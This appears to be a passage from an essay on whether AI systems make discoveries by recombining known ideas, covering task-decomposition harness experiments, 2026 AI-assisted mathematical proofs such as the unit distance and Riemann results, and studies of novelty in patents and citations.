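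Critics of iterated amplification have questioned whether problems can be split reliably enough for a safety plan to depend on it. Production lines and markets show that many large problems can be split among people who each know only a small part. But the plan needs nearly every subproblem to split as well, and one that can't be split could block it. One critic noted that a group of a hundred can do anything one member can do in a month by letting that member do it, so the harder question is whether a group can succeed when nobody does a large share of the thinking. The critic was more hopeful about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world.

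Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a strategy) from execution (following it). Their puzzle tested only execution, because every prompt contained the strategy. They also built a more general version in which some model calls propose ways to split a problem in two and others vote on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But splitting a multiplication into smaller ones is textbook knowledge, so these results do not show that models could find a split that nobody has taught.

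Sometimes most of the difficulty is in finding the split. In the word-counting problem from *OMEGA*, for example, only trivial steps remain once someone thinks of subtracting the three forbidden words from the total. A harness would make those steps reliable, but it would not necessarily supply the idea of subtracting. Splitting a task may be strictly easier than solving it unaided, as Christiano and his co-authors argued, but the difference can be very small.

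### The Mismanaged Geniuses hypothesis

In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (April 2026), Zhang, Li and Khattab propose that the leading language models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities, and that poor use of individual calls is holding them back. They expect more progress from teaching models to split tasks and manage other models than from making single models larger. As evidence, they report that a four-billion-parameter model in the RLM harness solved almost no search tasks in million-token texts. After reinforcement learning on a much easier version with 32,000-token texts, it solved all of the million-token tasks.

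They add that splitting the task must itself be in distribution for the model. The hypothesis is therefore more informative about new tasks that call for familiar kinds of split than about problems whose solution depends on a split nobody has thought of.

The LongCoT benchmark seemed to count against the hypothesis. Its problems consist of many linked subproblems that models can solve separately, but the LongCoT paper reported that leading models solved fewer than 10% of the full set. The paper also tested RLMs and concluded that "context decomposition is different from task decomposition". It argues that cutting up a long text is fairly easy, but that RLMs have much more trouble when each subproblem depends on several others.

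In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab replied with an experiment on an easier set of about 500 LongCoT problems. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the RLM harness and got mixed results.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 in the RLM harness |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% |
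| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% |
| All problems | 38.7% | 50.6% |

The LongCoT paper had already warned that running code inflates scores in chess and logic, where a program can search for the answer. In mathematics and computer science, Zhang and Khattab found that the root often tried a brute-force search that ran out of time. It sometimes split the problem sensibly but rarely checked the answers its sub-agents returned. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the runs overnight and write a page of advice, and the overall score rose to 65.6%. Similar advice did not help GPT-5.2 without the harness.

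This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 could solve more of these problems than its first scores suggested, and that better management caused the improvement. It is weaker evidence that models can manage themselves, because GPT-5.2 did not work out the improved approach unaided. RLM-27B also had help, since it learned from programs that Opus 5.5 had proposed. Claude Code wrote its advice after reading attempts at the same set of problems, so some of the gain may not carry over to others. Its advice about timeouts and unchecked answers could help with an unsolved problem, but the prompt also described the structure of LongCoT's problems and included a worked example. Working out that structure may be the difficult part of an unsolved problem.

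## AI proofs in 2026 and how much of them was already known

Unsolved problems are a better test than benchmarks of whether models can find combinations that nobody taught them. In early 2025, well-informed people could still argue that no language model had produced a new insight, and there was no good answer to Dwarkesh Patel's question about why models had made no discoveries. Fortune (2026) dates the change to mid-2025, when models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a question that had been open for 80 years, and larger results followed within months.

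Experts can identify where each piece of a mathematical proof came from. They have done this thoroughly for the May result but have hardly started on the largest result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Erdős's grid

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by changing which distance in the grid counts as one unit. In a grid with a spacing of 1, a point has four neighbors at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives every point away from the edges 16 neighbors at distance 1, which makes about 8n pairs.

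We can find distances that occur even more often by treating each grid point as a Gaussian integer, a number a + bi where i is the square root of −1. In the Gaussian integers, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 splits into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at distance √65 from zero, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of choices but also lengthens the distance, which has to fit inside the grid, so the number of neighbors grows very slowly with the size of the grid.

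Erdős's grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper limit, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

According to OpenAI (2026), its model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above zero. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof and a reflection on it from each of the nine mathematicians.

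### The new construction

Erdős used more and more primes in a single number system, while the new construction keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems.

Adding further roots, such as √5 or √13 alongside i, gives a larger system. The system's degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, so it is 2 for numbers of the form a + bi and 4 once √5 is included. In a well-chosen system of degree 2f, a prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors instead of one. A single prime then gives f independent choices, so larger primes are not needed.

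In large systems, however, these factors are usually ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors, and a product of ideals may not correspond to any actual number. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to a number. Taking k factors from each pair allows k + 1 mixtures, so f pairs give (k + 1)^f products. If the system has h classes, then by the pigeonhole principle at least one class contains at least (k + 1)^f / h of the products. Dividing all the products in that class by one of them gives that many actual numbers.

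Dividing each of these numbers by its mirror image (the same number with i replaced by −i) gives a number at distance exactly 1 from zero. With Gaussian integers, for example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) equals (3 + 4i)/5.

The argument fails if h, the number of classes, grows too fast. This number is at most a quantity called the discriminant, which in most series of growing systems soon far exceeds the number of products. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of number systems, each containing the one before, in which the discriminant stays below r raised to the power of the degree, for some fixed r. Alon and colleagues give an example in which r is 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 = 510,510 and the prime 101 splits completely at every stage.

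The last step turns the numbers into points in the plane. A number in a system of degree 2f has f possible positions in the plane, depending on which values its roots take (for example, whether √5 is positive or negative). Together, the f positions define one point in a space of 2f dimensions, where suitable numbers of the system form a regular lattice. The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded region of that space. Adding a number of size one to a point moves it by exactly one unit in each of the f positions. The proof then keeps only one position per point, which puts the whole set in the plane and preserves those unit distances.

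If the system has u^f numbers of size one, there are at least about (πu/36v)^f pairs per point, where v depends only on r. A large enough k makes πu/36v greater than 1. The number of points and the number of pairs per point then both grow exponentially with f, so the number of pairs per point grows as a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős thought impossible. In the 510,510 example the power is about 6 × 10^-38. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton and one of the nine, has shown that it can be 0.014.

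### The known pieces and the new step

Nearly every piece of the proof has a precedent. Mathematicians had already counted numbers of size one in a fixed system. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used the pigeonhole principle together with small primes that split, although they needed only one number, while this proof needs many. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof requires. Other researchers had used infinite towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions.

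Alon and colleagues say in one place that the new step is letting the degree grow without limit. In another they credit two lemmas, one that produces the numbers of size one and one that turns a lattice rich in them into points in the plane. The first lemma follows Ellenberg and Venkatesh's idea, so the growing degree seems the most clearly new part. It has precedents in coding and sphere packing, but those problems already involve high dimensions, while nothing in a question about the plane suggests using them.

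Sawin explains why the step was hard to see. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. He calculated that this gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever system one picks. Anyone who tried it would conclude that the choice of system doesn't matter. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using systems of limited degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a long time to think through.

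So at least one expert had the decisive idea and judged it not worth pursuing. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, says a human discoverer would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős always believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough about towers to see that suitable ones exist.

### Where the nine disagree

Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Noga Alon calls it an outstanding achievement, and Daniel Litt says it is the first autonomous AI result that he finds exciting in itself. Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the construction generalizes Erdős's own. He notes that the construction introduces no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably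 have required. Victor Wang points out that sequences of growing degree had already been decisive in other parts of number theory.

Melanie Matchett Wood doubts that the problem was beyond people. She believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine people who worked on the AI's solution would have found a counterexample if it had started looking a month earlier and spent as long on it as they did on the solution. She adds that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Her claim about the group is plausible, but being told to look for a counterexample would have revealed the most surprising part of the answer, that one exists. Wood also objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work, although the model was in some sense familiar with all of it.

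Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, misheard the news and spent an evening thinking that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could more easily imagine a computer reaching by trying many things, without a major new idea. He then suggested a way to measure how hard a proof is to find, based on the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it, written in a code that gives common hints short names. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t to reconstruct the proof, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possibilities.

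For this problem, the hints would begin with "look for a counterexample". That hint is worth one bit to someone who thought the conjecture equally likely to be true or false, and log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, to someone who thought it 95% likely to be true. A later hint, which Sawin proposed, is to try number systems of growing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, because most of the remaining ideas were in the literature. He thinks the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a closely related Erdős problem would be considerably longer.

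He describes this as speculation, and he doesn't expect AI to stay limited to proofs with short hints. By his measure, though, the model's result is a good example of novelty that comes from combining known steps. The nine disagree mostly about how much credit to give for choosing and pursuing an unpromising approach based on known material.

### Finishing what people had started

In September, AI helped complete a proof using an approach that people had designed. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations add friction. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof, made with significant AI input, that this can happen in the Euler equations and several others if a smooth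 outside force acts on the fluid.

Tao (2026) credited the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a flow in stages, adding small, rapidly varying ripples that the slower parts of the flow amplify until the ripples take over. They had made this work on similar equations only with rougher forces. Buckmaster insisted that the key ideas were theirs and told Scientific American that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI announced its own solution of the Navier–Stokes problem the same day. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that the announcement set off a debate about the credit due to people and machines.

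By November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had proofs for the case with no outside force, working with Matei Coiculescu on the Euler equations. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the paths experts expected. The method is to compute an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. People had supplied much of the insight and AI made the execution feasible, in the terms Meyerson and colleagues used for the Tower of Hanoi.

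### A batch of 4,000 problems

On 6 October, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives the number as 377. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

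That is a high rate for problems without known solutions, but lists of open problems mix famous questions with ones that hardly anyone has tried, and "progress" can mean a partial result. Litt's remark about the unit distance problem also applies here. A mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results have come from going through whole lists. Some of the remaining 91% may have solutions made of familiar parts that the model missed, and others may need something that does not exist yet.

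Part of the model's advantage is its knowledge of the literature. François Charton of the start-up AxiomMath told Physics World that language models are good at finding similar problems and proofs in past work. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as cautioning that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

The October batch's result on Landau–Siegel zeros shows how much one can do without new branches of mathematics. These zeros are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behavior of prime numbers, and number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. The model proved that they do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians then competed to simplify the proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford got an elegant version from conversations with Astra and said that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto,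 an undergraduate at Cambridge, used AI models to cut the proof to three pages. He said he had been aiming for more elementary classical machinery, which happened to make the proof shorter.

Specialists such as Andrew Granville, who told Quanta that he had really tried to find a proof, had missed a three-page one built largely on classical methods. This is strong evidence that valuable combinations of familiar components had not yet been found.

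### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some trivial exceptions, has a real part of 1/2. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The generalized version makes the same claim about a larger family, the L-functions. In August 2026, Claude made progress on the distribution of primes, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

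On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved both versions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

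Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's outline of the idea. The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for systems built from polynomials. Stepanov used functions that vanish several times over at the same point, which can be detected by taking derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts, an established method for passing between families of highly symmetric functions. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

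On this account, the proof combines an old strategy and a known tool in an unexpected way, but the account is brief and comes from one of the discoverers. Alpöge himself does not yet fully understand all the mathematics involved. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and the study of symmetry. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

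Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, was more skeptical. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result amazing but argued that current AI could not have achieved it alone, because a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months. As far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques or concepts. He compared it to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which relied on brute force and did not generalize to much else.

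Marcus's point about guidance is fair. Alpöge's timeline of the argument covers only about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, but he steered Claude to the setting where the idea worked, and says that Claude "far outpaced" him only near the end. The choice of route was therefore partly human. Marcus's remark about new concepts carries less weight, because he made it two days after the announcement, before anyone could have read the proof closely. The proof also did not need to be so long. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length.

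In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by AlphaGo that at first baffled professional Go players. He means that AI has overtaken people. But if an AI's safety depends on it making human-like choices, a proof full of such moves would be more worrying than one made of ordinary steps.

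Lean code doesn't show whether a proof is new or already known. Lean's library lacks much published mathematics, so a textbook theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean and an entirely new idea both appear as statements with long proofs. Someone has to recognize each statement and find it in the literature. Rubinstein has begun to do this in a 265-page draft guide, which includes a census of the published results that the Lean code uses. Whatever remains after such a census would be a rough upper limit on what is new.

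Written explanations may not solve the problem either. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof released with it, so studying the written proof would teach a reader little about the ideas in the code Lean checked.

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that critics can no longer object, as they could to all the earlier results, that AI might have been solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. His reason is that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI, more often than any other problem. This answers the objection, but it does not show how far Claude would have got without Alpöge.

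### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is at the other extreme of length. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it in 1939, and it concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one point into another. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the polynomials, measures how much the rule stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can always undo the first.

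In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. To check it, one calculates the map's Jacobian determinant, which must be a nonzero constant, and shows that the map sends two different points to the same point. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials of degree 7 or less in three variables have a total of 360 coefficients, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try.

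The components are clearly familiar, since they are only powers of x, y and z with coefficients. But the finished polynomials don't show how anyone found them, whereas a long proof at least includes its intermediate ideas. For a short object, only a record of the search can show whether a person might have taken the steps that led to it.

### How human-like the steps were

These results show that valuable combinations of familiar components existed and that AI models could find them, but not that the models stayed close to human data while finding them. OpenAI describes the model that solved the unit distance problem as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no added program to search for proof strategies. But developers also train reasoning models on rewards, which can move them away from their base models.

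Shankar found the finished proof human in style, but noticed that most of the model's written reasoning went into constructing a counterexample to a widely believed conjecture, which is not how most people had spent their time. Tsimerman suggests that AI may have an edge because it can work for longer in "more treacherous waters" without being overwhelmed. The subject matter at each step was familiar, but a person would probably have given up.

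To find out directly, a researcher would take the transcript that led to the proof and calculate the probability that the model's base model would have produced each piece, given everything before it. The base model should predate the discovery, since otherwise its training data may describe the discovery.

The total surprise and the largest single surprise both matter. Suppose reinforcement learning made a successful transcript 10^12 times more likely. The increase could come from about forty choices, each of which the trained model makes twice as often as the base model, or from a single step that the base model would take once in a trillion attempts. The penalty under the prior is the same in both cases. In the first case, no step would look strange to a reader, though the small preferences would still add up, as they do in repeated drafting.

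The scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. Reasoning models often write in a clipped private style that the base model would rate as improbable even when the idea is ordinary, so the fairest comparison is with the same reasoning model's failed attempts on similar problems. Gowers also raises the possibility that a good deal of unwritten thinking goes into each written step, in which case the transcript would understate how much the model had searched.

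A simpler test would cover only the decisive idea, which was to let the degree grow. The researcher would cut the transcript just before the model thought of it, draw 10,000 continuations from the base model, and count how many propose it. If a hundred did, the idea would be well within the range of human-like choices, as Tsimerman's experience suggests. If none did, its probability would very likely be below one in 3,000. OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation, but those were trained models. It has published only an abridged version of the original reasoning, and outsiders have no access to the base model, so for now only the company could run either test.

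## How often past discoveries combined existing ideas

Nine mathematicians traced nearly every piece of the unit distance proof to earlier work. Many human discoveries might also trace largely to earlier work if examined as closely. If so, a system that can only combine familiar components could still make most kinds of discovery.

The philosopher Paul Thagard has defended the strongest version of this idea, that all creative products combine mental representations. In 2012 he tested it on 100 famous scientific discoveries and 100 famous inventions by trying to identify the representations, such as words or pictures, that had gone into each one. He managed this for all 200. If the cases were a random sample, the true share of exceptions would be below about 1.5%.

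The examples were not a random sample, and the test is easy to pass because any hypothesis stated in a sentence joins several concepts. "Germs cause disease" joins germs, causes and disease, and it would pass even if the scientist had just invented the concept of a germ. Compositional novelty also requires that the components were already familiar, so a better test needs a record of when each component first appeared.

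### Two centuries of patents

US patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues treated these codes as the components of inventions and studied the patents granted from 1790 to 2010.

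Of these patents, 77% carried at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents carried only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. Until about 1870, new codes appeared almost as fast as new patents. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, while the numbers of patents and new combinations of codes kept growing together. Over the whole period, about 60% of patents had a combination of codes that no earlier patent had.

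Inventors did not choose their combinations at random. The current list of about 161,000 codes allows some 13 billion pairs, so random choices would almost never repeat, and Youn and colleagues note that many combinations, such as "espresso-making toothbrushes", would be of little use. Inventors also often combined related technologies. In about half of today's patents with several codes, all the codes are from one broad class of technology, up from about 30% in the decades after the Second World War. Even in the patent on the recombinant DNA technique, which lets biologists splice genes together, 20 of the 24 codes are from a single class.

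These figures are good evidence that most patented inventions reuse known technologies, but they probably overstate how early the components existed. The count had already reached about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, more than nine-tenths of today's total. This may be partly because examiners attach each new code to every earlier patent that fits, so a technology that nobody recognized as distinct until 1950 can be recorded as existing in 1880.

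The 60% figure also overstates novelty, because Youn and colleagues count exact sets of codes. A patent with codes A, B and C is a new combination even if hundreds of earlier patents carry A and B. Many patents also protect small improvements, so the share that combine old parts is weak evidence about the rare inventions that change a field.

### Mostly familiar, with a few odd pairs

Citations are a rough way to identify influential work. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined 17.9 million papers from all fields of science, using the journals each paper cited to represent the areas of knowledge it drew on.

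They counted how often papers cited each pair of journals together. They then shuffled the citations by computer, keeping the number of citations to and from every paper the same, to see how often each pair would occur by chance. A pair's score is the actual count minus the average chance count, divided by the standard deviation of the chance counts. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, meaning that papers cited the two together more often than expected by chance, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, a pair cited less often than expected.

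A paper's median score shows how conventional its typical pairing was, and its 10th-percentile score shows whether it also contained some unusual pairings. Most papers were very conventional. In the 1990s, fewer than 3% had a median below zero, and only about 41% had a 10th-percentile score below zero. The table shows how many papers in each group became hits, meaning they were among the 5% most cited after eight years.

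| | Some unusual pairings | No unusual pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Median conventionality in the upper half | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Median conventionality in the lower half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were thus very conventional in most respects and unusual in a few, and success peaked at the 85th to 95th percentile of conventionality. This pattern is encouraging for compositional novelty because it resembles an argument in which nearly every step is ordinary. About 50% of papers with three or more authors contained unusual pairings, compared with 36% of papers by one author, and the teams' papers were otherwise no less conventional. Even in the most successful group, about 91% of papers were not hits.

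*Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports a reanalysis with a different statistic and argues that journal pairs ignore differences between fields and between journals. Uzzi and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection by repeating their analysis in 243 separate fields, with largely the same result. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) applied their method to another database, judged each paper's conventionality against papers from the same decade, and released the scores for others to use.

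A reference list shows how authors present their work, which may differ from how they arrived at it. Uzzi and colleagues give the example of Newton, who presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in developing them. A count based on what the *Principia* presents would have missed the calculus, its newest component.

### How surprising the best combinations are

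Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, studied about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. For each year, they built a model to predict which combinations of keywords and which combinations of cited journals would appear next. The model rated a combination as more likely if its parts were close to each other in earlier work and already widely used. Given one real combination of keywords and one random one, it identified the real one 98% of the time in biomedicine, 97% in physics and 95% for patents.

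A paper counted as surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability. A generative prior penalizes outputs using much the same quantity, but here the improbable papers did best. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as random papers to be among the 10% most cited of their year. Papers with the most surprising sources were four times as likely, and papers surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were in that top 10%.

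A strong prior trained on the literature would therefore make a system less likely to produce many of the papers that turned out to matter. The effect may be smaller than this suggests, because the surprising part is the choice of subject. Once a biologist has decided to apply an unfamiliar physical method to a protein, each step of the work may be routine. One unusual choice followed by many ordinary ones is far more probable under the prior than a series of unusual choices.

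Shi and Evans also found that the unusual choice often came from outsiders. Papers whose authors had worked furthest from their usual fields, to solve a problem for a distant audience, were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. This distance predicted hits better than a team with varied backgrounds or a member with a varied career.

Nobel-winning papers in medicine had more surprising combinations of keywords than the average paper, but less surprising combinations of sources. Shi and Evans suggest that prize committees undervalue work that crosses disciplines. It may also be that the greatest discoveries tend to join unfamiliar things within one field. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reviews two other studies. In a study of 230,000 physics papers, two common measures of novel combination had no strong link to Nobel-winning work. In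 a study of 2,384 nanotechnology patents, those that opened new topics came more often from searching within a field than across fields.

All of these studies leave out work that failed before publication. Another study that Li and colleagues review, based on 6.4 million biomedical abstracts, found that research on new chemicals was harder to publish than research on well-studied ones, but earned more citations when it was published. Leaving out the failures could therefore make surprising projects look much more successful than they are. Suppose that 50% of ordinary projects are published and 10% of those become hits, while 10% of surprising projects are published and 50% of those become hits. Both kinds would then produce a hit 5% of the time.

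### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson's 1986 work on Raynaud's syndrome shows how a single combination can work from start to finish. Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up, which turns the skin white and then blue. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a search tool for biomedical researchers, describes the steps he took.

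Swanson first searched the medical literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was thicker than normal and that their red blood cells were less able to change shape, which they need to do to pass through narrow vessels. He then searched for articles on these properties of blood, keeping only those whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some of them reported that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. If Raynaud's involves thick blood and stiff cells, fish oil might help people who have it, but nobody had published that suggestion.

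Swanson called the two sets of articles "complementary but disjoint". According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, disjoint literatures have no articles in common because researchers in each field are unaware of the other. Swanson called the result undiscovered public knowledge and found other cases, including a link between magnesium and migraine. The Raynaud's case is a real-world version of the two-step questions that Llama 3.2 was given, which no single expert could answer. A language model has an advantage here because it was trained on both literatures.

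*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a later trial of the treatment in 32 patients, who took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. The researchers exposed the patients' hands to cold and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying illness, the cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

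The trial supports the idea only modestly. The researchers report a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9, but an exact calculation gives about a 12% chance of a split at least this favorable to fish oil if the treatment did nothing. Decades later, EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* still describes the evidence for such supplements as preliminary. The researchers may also have reached the idea by another route, since their stated reason for the trial was that these fatty acids improve how blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. Swanson's method produced a sensible hypothesis that nobody had published, using only familiar facts and a two-step inference, but it is much less clear whether the hypothesis was important.

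### Candles, light bulbs and displacement

Some researchers think a breakthrough displaces the dominant idea on a topic rather than combining existing ideas. In *Displacing Science*, Li, Lin and Wu (2024) base this argument on what they call functional equivalence. A light bulb and a lampshade have different functions, so they can go together. A candle and a light bulb have the same function, so there is little sense in combining them, and one replaces the other. Combining things with different functions can produce something new, such as a microwave oven with a built-in television, but it would replace neither ovens nor televisions. On this view, Weitzman's model of growth leaves out displacement because it treats ideas only as things to combine.

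They measure displacement with the disruption index. For any paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and c the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 10 cite only its references, D is 0.7. Because citations concentrate on a few works, the index mainly compares a paper with its most-cited reference. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix scores 0.96. Its most-cited reference, a paper by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey from the same year, proposed a triple helix, and later scientists had little reason to cite it.

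In *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), the same three researchers compared D with a score like that of Uzzi and colleagues across 41 million papers. Papers that cited more unusual pairs of journals tended to have lower D, in every broad field, period and team size. The researchers had also asked 20 scientists to name papers that broke with earlier work, and the ten most frequent choices had an average D of 0.58. One was Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which introduced the abstract machine behind the modern computer. It cites seven works, all by mainstream logicians and mathematicians, so its references make it look conventional.

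The ten breakthroughs are weaker evidence against recombination than they first appear. Nine have a score for unusual pairings, and five of those score above zero. That is about the same share as among papers in general, so novelty did not predict a breakthrough in this group. It did not rule one out either, since one of the five, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's 1998 paper on small-world networks, is in the top 1% for novelty.

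Li and colleagues also compared 2,461 pairs of earlier and later versions of the same work. When authors added more unusual references, D fell by about 0.0009 for each point of novelty. If a paper rose from zero to the top 5% for novelty, its D would fall by about 0.02, which is small compared with 0.58. Part of that decline may come from longer reference lists. One work in the sample had 11 references as a conference paper and 47 as a journal article. Anyone who cites the longer version has more chances to cite one of its references too, which lowers D regardless of the work's content.

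In 2024 they replied to critics that the index depends on how famous a paper's top reference is and how often later authors cite the two together. They argued that the length of the reference list has no effect once these two quantities are held fixed. But their formula calculates D from the same two quantities, so the check is nearly circular. The index is also unstable. Between the 2024 and 2025 analyses, Turing's score changed from 0.22 to 0.71, and that of the paper that introduced the transformer from 0.03 to 0.46.

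Their interpretation has also changed. Lin, Evans and Wu (2021), in *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord*, reported that highly atypical papers were the most likely to disrupt a field. Three years later, Li and colleagues wrote that the earlier results agreed with their new ones, and that they had misinterpreted the earlier results because they had not yet understood what the two measures capture. The correction shows that these measures leave room for opposite conclusions.

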